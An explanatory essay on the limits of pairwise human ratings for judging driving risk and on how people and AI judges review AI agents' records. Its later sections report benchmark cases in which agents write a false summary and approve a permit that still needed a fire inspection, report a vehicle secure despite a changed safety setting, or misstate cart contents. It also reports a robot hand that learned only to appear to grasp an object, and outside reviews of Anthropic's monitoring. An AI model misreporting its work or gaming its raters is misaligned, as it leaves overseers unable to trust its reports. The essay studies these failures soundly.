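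The scores do contain more than a ranking. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, A scores 2.2 above C, and the model predicts that 90% would choose A over C. But the scores still measure agreement between raters. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), the model treats fixing an obvious spelling error in a chatbot's answer as just as large an improvement as replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate health information, because nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases.

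Most comparison datasets make this worse by including only one judgment per pair. A single choice can't show whether 60% or 99% of raters would have agreed with it.

### When the order is enough

Some jobs only require ranking scenes by danger. An engineer with time to review 50 clips out of 10,000 wants the 50 most dangerous, and doesn't need to know the chance of a crash in each. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the same point about collision warnings in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*. A system that ranks moments correctly by danger can warn the driver whenever its score passes a threshold, and engineers can set the threshold by counting false alarms.

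A pairwise ranking is not enough when someone has to trade safety against something else. Suppose two planners drive through the same three scenes. Planner A stops for a cyclist whom planner B almost hits, but planner B is slightly smoother in the other two scenes, so it wins two of the three comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can reliably solve this problem using comparisons alone. Two developers might agree about which planner did better in each of three scenes but disagree about whether the near miss outweighs the other two. They would give identical answers to every comparison but want different planners, so any method that uses only those answers must pick the wrong planner for one of them.

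Pairwise tests can easily miss this problem. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) describes a survey with seven pairs of paths, each designed to isolate one main factor. In one pair, only one path hits a vehicle. In another, both paths are safe but one is shorter. Such pairs can show that people dislike collisions and detours, but not how long a detour they would accept to avoid a small chance of a collision.

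### A risky merge that usually works

Luck causes a further problem. Suppose a planner can merge into a tight gap or wait for a larger one. Merging saves four seconds but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. Raters compare 500 clips of the merge with 500 clips of the car waiting. The chance that they see any crash at all is:

1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39

There is a 61% chance that every merge the raters see ends well. In that case, raters who judge by what they see will prefer merging every time, because it gets the car there sooner. If they see one crash, merging still wins 499 of 500 comparisons, a score gap of 6.2 in its favour.

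Collecting more clips wouldn't help, because each crash counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly jerky merge. In 100,000 clips, the raters would see about 100 crashes, but merging would still win 99.9% of the comparisons. A planner trained to merge this way would cause one crash for every 67 minutes it saved.

Raters could learn from near misses that merging is risky. But if one merge in 20 was alarmingly close and they marked down all of those, they would still prefer merging 95% of the time. They might not mark down all of them, because people often see a near miss as a success.

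*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem with a simple gamble. A safe option is worth 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe option is better. But in both cases, someone comparing outcomes would rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the comparisons contain no information about which option to choose.

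### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

This would matter less if raters compared the decisions in the clips instead of the outcomes. Developers who train software on people's choices usually assume that raters compare outcomes. In their model, each event in a clip earns or loses points, called rewards, and people tend to choose the clip with the higher total.

Knox and colleagues think this is often wrong and give an example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

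Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible decisions. When chance plays no part:

regret = best total possible at the start − (points during the clip + best total possible at the end)

Suppose a crash scores −100 points and a scrape scores −5. The first car could avoid any harm at the start, but by the end of the clip it can't avoid a crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car's best possible outcome from the start is a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Regret therefore favours the second clip. It also suits near misses, because it penalises a driver for getting into danger even if the clip ends before any harm occurs.

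Knox and colleagues tested which assumption better fits real choices by having people compare clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Predicting these choices from regret gave an error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing.

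Regret did better, but neither assumption predicted the choices well. The three scores roughly correspond to assigning probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% to the answers people chose. The game also had no randomness, so it couldn't show whether people would mark down a reckless merge that happened to work. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that the outcome will sway many people unless it is hidden from them.

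Developers also need to know which kind of judgement they collected. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, points out that many developers train on real people's choices while assuming those choices reflect only outcomes.

### What raters believe about the car

To judge a decision by regret, a rater needs an idea of what the driver could have done. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car never makes mistakes, but much worse if it drifts. Two raters who agree about everything in the clips could still choose different roads if they disagree about how likely the car is to drift.

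Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated driving. One group of people first watched a video of a car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in each pair it saved time in one and drove more cautiously in the other.

People who had seen a video of the car crashing made more cautious choices than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). If one person were picked at random from each of these groups, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about two times in three. The group that saw no video didn't differ clearly from either of the others.

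These results cover only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of those to make the groups equal. The effect could be larger or smaller among ordinary raters.

Raters have good reason to prefer caution from a driver who has just crashed, so it would be unfair to call this effect a bias. But they can reach opposite verdicts on the same two clips, and the recorded choice doesn't show why. Dandekar and colleagues recommend first showing raters a representative sample of the car's driving. They warn that a developer could use the same method to steer raters towards a preferred answer by hiding the car's failures.

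That would give raters more accurate beliefs, but some may still have no settled view on how to weigh caution against speed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's answers to complex questions often don't express a genuine preference, and that researchers should check for this before combining the answers.

### When one rater in ten sees the hazard

Combining answers can also hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose ten raters compare a quick turn with a slow one. Nine prefer the quick turn because it saves a little time, which they would each value at 1 point. The tenth notices a cyclist behind a parked van and would value the quick turn at −100. The quick turn wins 90% of the choices and scores 2.2 higher than the slow one. But the average of the ten values is (9 − 100) ÷ 10, or −9.1, which strongly favours the slow turn.

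Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this problem is general. When raters differ in ways the data don't record, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. This rule gives too little weight to strong preferences, because a rater who sees a deadly hazard gets one vote, the same as a rater who dislikes waiting. They prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the order of the options by their average value across raters.

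Pooling works better when disagreement is just noise. If raters' errors follow the same pattern for every option, the model usually recovers the right order. Near misses are unlikely to meet that condition, because a hidden cyclist appears in only some clips and affects the ratings of only those who notice it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range could be a sign that raters saw different things, and the organiser could then ask the tenth rater what he or she saw.

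The dissenter may be wrong. A rater who misjudged the car's speed would also report a serious hazard, and giving extreme answers more weight would let one careless or dishonest person decide the result. Replaying the clip to look for the cyclist is better than outvoting the dissenter or automatically deferring to them.

### Ranking whole traffic scenes

The raters described so far judged one vehicle's behaviour. Developers of traffic simulators have also asked people to judge everyone in a scene at once. An early attempt, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023), used software to generate five versions of each of 500 scenes. People picked the most realistic version or said that none was realistic.

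The researchers used these choices to train a model that scored realism, then used the scores to improve the simulator. The share of vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27% to 5%. This was a large improvement for a simulator of that time, but it mostly shows that people can recognise impossible traffic. They were asked about realism, and a realistic near miss is still dangerous. A simulator that never produced realistic near misses would be less useful for testing safety.

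Ranking whole scenes also takes a long time. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025), five people ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations by realism. The last row of the table shows how many pairs of road users could come into conflict in each simulation.

| Road users in the scene | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
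| Average time to rank two simulations | 0.7 s | 4.9 s | 9.8 s | 29.4 s | 42.1 s |
| Pairs of road users | 0 | 45 | 190 | 780 | 3,160 |

With 80 road users in a scene, people spent about a hundredth of a second per pair of road users, and even less given that they had two simulations to watch, so they can't have checked every possible conflict. They probably looked for something obviously odd or went by a general impression. That might be good enough for judging realism, but it would overlook many near misses.

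Tian and Goel estimated that one person would need 633 days to rank all the simulations they wanted to use, so they replaced the raters with a calculation. Their software generates 64 simulations of each recorded scene, measures how closely each one matches what happened, and treats the 16 closest as better than the 16 furthest. This raised the simulator's realism score from 0.721 to 0.739. *RLFTSim* (2026) cites the ranking times as a reason to avoid human labels, and also trains its simulator with a calculated measure of realism.

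People still influence the result, because Tian and Goel chose what counts as similar. They gave differences in collisions a weight of 10, distance from the edge of the road 5, clearance from other road users 2, and speed 1. Simulations are also ranked by how closely they match the recording, however well or badly the people in it drove. If a recorded driver cut in front of a cyclist without hitting them, a simulation that repeats the near miss will rank above one in which the driver waits. That makes sense for a simulator meant to imitate traffic, but it would be a poor way to rank safety.

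### Learning the order of risk without raters

Li and colleagues offer the best reply to these objections. They also train a Bradley–Terry model on comparisons, but they take the comparisons from facts about recorded events. Each one states that one moment of driving was more dangerous than another, for one of three reasons:

- **Time:** the moment came later in the build-up to the same crash or near miss.
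- **Type of event:** it came from a crash or near miss, and the other moment came from ordinary driving.
- **Physics:** it is a copy of the other moment with one thing made worse, such as a smaller gap or a higher closing speed.

Luck matters much less in pairwise ranking because a near miss counts as dangerous even though nobody was hurt.

Comparisons still don't fix the scale of the scores, so Li and colleagues tie the moments around impact to a fixed high score and penalise the model if it scores earlier moments above a lower cap. They trained the model on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-car study, then tested it on that study and on crashes from the larger American study, SHRP2. The table compares it with GSSM, the Delft measure of unusually small gaps. The false-alarm rate is an average over settings that catch at least 90% of dangerous events.

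| Test | Model | False-alarm rate | Best share of warnings that were correct, catching at least 90% | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car | GSSM | 17% | 97.2% | 3.5 s |
| 100-Car | Comparison-based | 3% | 99.4% | 4.3 s |
| SHRP2 crashes | GSSM | 24% | 93.7% | 2.6 s |
| SHRP2 crashes | Comparison-based | 14% | 93.7% | 6.0 s |

The extra warning time on SHRP2 is impressive because the model had never trained on data from that study. At the setting in the fourth column, its warnings were no more likely to be correct than GSSM's, but it did better across the whole range of sensitive settings.

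The test was easier than real driving because the safe sequences from the 100-car study excluded any braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared, well below the 4 that researchers have assumed for normal braking. A model that can tell danger from very calm driving may still be unable to tell it from a brisk but safe stop.

Dangerous events were also far more common in the data than on the road. Suppose one stretch of driving in 1,300 were dangerous, matching the share of SHRP2 trips with a crash or near miss. A 3% false-alarm rate would then produce about 39 false alarms for each dangerous stretch, so only about one warning in 40 would be correct. A model can therefore rank moments very well even if its high scores correspond to a small chance of harm. The fixed score at impact doesn't solve this, because a moment with half that score doesn't necessarily have half the chance of a crash.

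Li and colleagues have shown that a computer can learn a useful order of risk from comparisons that are mostly right. They say that judging which of two situations is more dangerous is often easier than estimating the chance of a collision, but no raters took part in their experiments, so they haven't shown that people could supply such comparisons. The model also handles only the car and one other road user at a time, and they leave scenes with several road users to future work.

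Researchers could use their data to test raters fairly easily, by showing people two moments from different stages of the same crash or near miss, hiding the ending, and asking which was more dangerous. If people usually chose the later moment, that would be evidence that they can see risk build. If they did no better than chance six seconds before impact, when the model's warning often came, pairwise comparison wouldn't be enough to make their judgments useful at that stage.

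### Recovering the size of a risk

The simplest remedy is to ask about safety separately. A rater choosing the better clip may be thinking about comfort, speed, the likelihood of a crash or its severity. Even a question about risk combines likelihood and severity. In the ratings that Xiang and colleagues collected, the danger of an accident had a weight of 0.77 and its likelihood had a weight of 0.30. An organiser could instead ask which clip was more likely to end in a collision, which collision would have been worse, and which driver behaved better.

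Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence from chatbots for asking people separate questions. They trained scoring models on people's choices and tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on choices about harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on choices about both harmlessness and helpfulness. But the harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer would also need a helpfulness model and a rule for combining the two.

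Asking raters more questions also takes more time. For *WorldLens* (2025), ten people scored computer-generated driving videos on four qualities. They spent just over two minutes on each annotation and more than 930 hours in total.

Asking about each quality separately still only ranks the options on that quality. Graded comparisons also ask how much better one option is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Giving an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. In a small experiment with pairs of chatbots that differed on three prompts, training with the amounts selected the chatbot that people preferred overall 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training with choices alone.

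For driving, seconds might be a more natural unit than money. A rater could give the longest time the car should have waited to avoid a close pass. Answers of a minute for one pass and two seconds for another would give an engineer much more information than a ranking. But this measures how bad the risk seems to the rater. Someone who can't see the difference between a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash and a 1 in 100,000 chance will give about the same time for both.

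Anchor clips, which show types of encounter with known crash rates, could connect the ranking to real risk. An organiser would have raters compare them with the new clips. Suppose an anchor from a type of encounter that ends in a crash once in 10,000 times scores 1, and an anchor from a type that ends in a crash once in 100 times scores 3. If each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor, a new clip that scores 2 would have a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The organiser could check that assumption with a third anchor. If raters put the anchors in the wrong order, the organiser would know not to trust their ranking of the other clips.

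Anchors seem the most promising of these remedies because only they check raters' judgments against crashes, but they are also the hardest to obtain. Crash records give a rate for a type of encounter, and the clip chosen to represent that type may be much safer or more dangerous than average. For some types, such as the left turn with a cyclist and a pedestrian, the 100-car study recorded too few events to give a usable rate.

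## Can people judge the safety of AI agents from their records?

Traffic researchers can compare ratings with crash records. AI agents are too new for anything similar, so developers rely on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to read an agent's record and decide whether it acted safely. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, to carry out tasks. Its record lists the instructions it received, the tools it used, what they returned and what it told the user.

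*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which an agent helps a city process building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the original records show that the fire inspection has to be repeated. The user, played by another AI model, keeps pressing for progress. The agent looks up the original records, writes that it found nothing to block approval, and approves the permit.

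A rater reading this record doesn't have to estimate speeds or distances, and can reread any line. The rater can also easily establish that the agent approved the permit. The likelihood and severity of harm are much harder to judge because they depend on things outside the record. The building may be safe, or its fire alarms may not work.

Agents can have near misses too. If the user had stopped before the last request, the agent would have written a false summary without changing the permit. A rater would then have to decide whether the summary was unsafe by itself.

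The evidence can also be easy to overlook. In a simulated case from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an agent checks a vehicle and reports that it appears secure and the alarm is on. But the data it received also record a change to the sensitivity of the collision-avoidance system. A rater who skims the data could miss this, and any injury would happen long after the record ends.

Software can do some of the checking. Jia and colleagues' program flags a record if the agent uses a tool that the scenario forbids, and its results matched those of four AI judges about 81–85% of the time. The AI judges flagged more problems than the program did in how agents responded to supervision. An agent can ignore a correction without using a forbidden tool.

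### Why 80% agreement can mean almost anything

To check their AI judge, Jia and colleagues had four students with backgrounds in AI label 160 records as safe or unsafe. The students worked in two pairs, and the members of each pair labelled the same records independently. They saw each full record, the type of risk and a short description of what the agent was allowed to do. The two labels matched for 128 records, or 80%.

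As with rare near misses, the meaning of that figure depends on how many records the students called unsafe. Here are two ways that a pair of raters could agree on 128 of 160 records:

| Records each rater calls unsafe | Both say unsafe | Both say safe | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 64 | 32 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0 | 128 | 32 | 80% | −0.11 |

In the bottom row, the raters never flag the same record.

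The students' result was probably closer to the top row. Jia and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke unsafe behaviour, and the AI judges called 47% of the full set unsafe on average. If the students' labels were similarly balanced, kappa was about 0.6. But if a company's agents rarely do anything unsafe, the same 80% agreement among its reviewers wouldn't show that they are as reliable as the students.

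The students also spent only two hours each on the task, or about 90 seconds per record if the pairs split the records evenly. More time might have improved their agreement, especially on records where the problem was a single line of data.

### Why other studies found different figures

In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement. Two raters independently labelled 216 records as safe, unsafe or a technical failure, and agreed on 210 of them (97%). The records came equally from three AI models with very different safety results. In the main tests, averaged across the types of risk, Claude-4.5-Sonnet behaved safely in about 79% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 15% and Qwen3-8B in 6%.

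This mix probably made some labels easy. Someone who called every Claude record safe and all the others unsafe would have matched the AI judge about 86% of the time. But the mix can't explain most of the agreement. If a third of the sample was safe, as those results imply, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was about 0.94.

A more likely explanation is that the raters had a specific test for each case. In one case, a user asks an agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time". The criterion requires the agent to notice that these instructions are ambiguous before it tries to book, so a rater only has to check whether the agent raised the problem first. Jia and colleagues' students had a description of the boundary but still had to decide whether the agent had respected it throughout the conversation.

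Specific criteria improved agreement on near misses too, but they also decide in advance part of what counts as unsafe. Chen, Hu and colleagues count wasted resources as a planning risk, so an agent can fail for running jobs one after another when it could have run them together. Two raters may agree that an agent did this, while a third person doubts that it was unsafe.

ATBench asks for a more detailed diagnosis. For each unsafe record, raters identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could result. Three graduate students who had researched agent safety labelled 50 unsafe records, and Li, Luo and colleagues compared their answers with the final labels:

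| Question | Categories | Match with final label | Kappa if categories were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the risk come from? | 8 | 84.7% | 0.83 |
| How did the agent fail? | 14 | 67.3% | 0.65 |
| What harm could result? | 10 | 84.7% | 0.83 |

The students had the most trouble classifying how the agent failed. That question has the most categories, and Li, Luo and colleagues say the categories are also closer in meaning. In the vehicle case, the official label is "insecure interaction or execution", but a rater could reasonably choose the category for giving inaccurate or unverified information, because the agent told the user that everything looked secure.

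Still, after correcting for chance, the students' worst result, 67%, is about as good as the 80% from ForesightSafety-SAGE. Two people choosing at random from 14 equally common categories would agree only 7% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose between safe and unsafe. The real categories probably weren't equally common, which would lower the kappas in the table.

These figures also compare each student with the final label, not with another student. Two students who each matched the label 67% of the time would agree with each other slightly less than half the time if their mistakes were unrelated.

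In a separate audit, five reviewers from the research team checked the existing labels on all 1,000 ATBench records. They switched only five records between safe and unsafe, but made 165 changes to the more detailed labels. The software had planned most of the labels when it generated the records. The reviewers could see these labels, which may have swayed them, as with the AI-suggested labels for driving. Li, Luo and colleagues describe the audit as a way to correct the data, not as a measure of agreement.

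### Which agent caused the failure?

Many systems divide a task among several agents. One might search the web, another write code and a third check the answer. When the answer is wrong, a developer needs to know which agent to fix.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures. They attribute each failure to the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

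*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its dataset, TraceElephant. The rule is to find the point where the system lost its last chance to recover. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through, the first agent is responsible under the Who&When rule and the second is responsible under the TraceElephant rule.

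Both rules are sensible, and a developer might want to fix both agents. But two careful raters who understand a record the same way could still blame different agents. The Virginia Tech codebook avoids a similar problem in traffic by recording the triggering event separately from fault.

Labelling failures is slow and uncertain, even with an agreed rule. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the Who&When failures. They divided the records among themselves, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. The discussion probably improved the final labels, but these don't show how often the experts would have disagreed if all three had labelled every record alone.

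Chen, Wang and colleagues measured raters' agreement before any discussion. Across 220 failures, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step. Agreement on the agent was above the 0.67 minimum that Betschinske and Peters used for braking, while agreement on the step was just below it.

Experts given more freedom agreed much less. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 records, without being told what a correct approach would look like. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. If one expert marked a step, the chance that a particular other expert had also marked it was about 48%.

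The records came from many of the same agent systems and test questions as TraceElephant's, so the difference probably has a lot to do with the instructions. TraceElephant's raters had to find one decisive step under a fixed rule, while In and colleagues' experts could mark as many steps as they liked.

Much of the disagreement is legitimate, according to In and colleagues. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and calls it a mistake when they start by writing code. Another thinks either approach is fine. But an expert may also leave a step unmarked because they overlooked the problem. The records for one system averaged 33 steps and took each expert about 31 minutes, so some oversights seem likely. Researchers could distinguish oversights from real disagreements by showing each expert the steps that the others had marked and asking whether the expert now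 agreed.

Asking broader questions avoids some of this difficulty. MAST, an earlier collection of 1,600 records, classifies the kinds of failure in a whole run but, according to In and colleagues, doesn't identify the step responsible. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know what usually goes wrong, but it doesn't show which agent to fix.

With an agent's record, unlike a traffic video, a developer can correct a suspected mistake and rerun the task from that point. TraceElephant includes the software for this. When Chen, Wang and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun the tasks, it found the step that caused the failure 33% of the time, compared with 30% when it could only read the record. The gain is small, and because agents can behave differently each time, one successful rerun doesn't prove that the corrected step caused the failure.

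### Do people catch mistakes when they review an agent's work?

The raters in these studies knew they were looking for problems, but someone using an agent at work may expect everything to be fine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

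People fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore have given little warning of these failures.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People's success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed.

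An obvious failure may make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came straight after one where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the result needs repeating. If the effect is real, an organiser could mix known failures into the records to help keep reviewers alert and to measure how many problems they miss.

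Changing how the record is displayed may help less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested two displays with 12 employees of a large technology company. Each person reviewed eight answers that an agent had found online, half of them wrong. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links to the evidence for each.

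People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display to 4.8 with the new one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed, since some requirements had a tick only because the agent had wrongly reported meeting them.

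In an earlier experiment with different displays, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a serious mistake in one step, such as reading a price from the wrong page.

Both studies tested whether people noticed wrong answers or faulty code, which isn't quite the same as judging safety. A reviewer might pay more attention before approving a large payment, but one who doesn't notice that the money is going to the wrong account can't judge how dangerous the payment is.

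Low detection rates also matter when developers plan how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39% human review and the other 30%. Such plans will be too optimistic if developers assume that reviewers catch every mistake they are shown.

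### When raters see only part of what happened

A careful reviewer can also be wrong because the evidence is incomplete. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that it had trained to grasp an object, using people's judgments of which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. As with the Karlsruhe photographs, the raters needed a second camera view, which adding more raters wouldn't have provided.

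This is worse than an ordinary rating error because the ratings were also used to train the robot. When people reward a robot for appearing to grasp an object, it learns to do that more often, whereas misjudging a near miss in a video doesn't change how the cars behave.

An agent's record can mislead people in a similar way. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one person asked an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The person believed the record that three items were in the online cart, but the browser showed only two.

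Records may also leave out what an agent was told, so an agent that seems to ignore a fact may never have received it. Many of the Who&When records contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of those failures.

An AI investigator with complete TraceElephant records named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. When the records left out the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. People might do better or worse with partial records, but they would lack the same evidence.

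Outside reviewers of AI companies face this problem on a larger scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which the AI developer Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

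They still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But even a careful reader who saw only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues had a partial view too, since they based their review entirely on Anthropic's report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for outside evaluators.

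Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give the public more information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what had been redacted. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledges could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.
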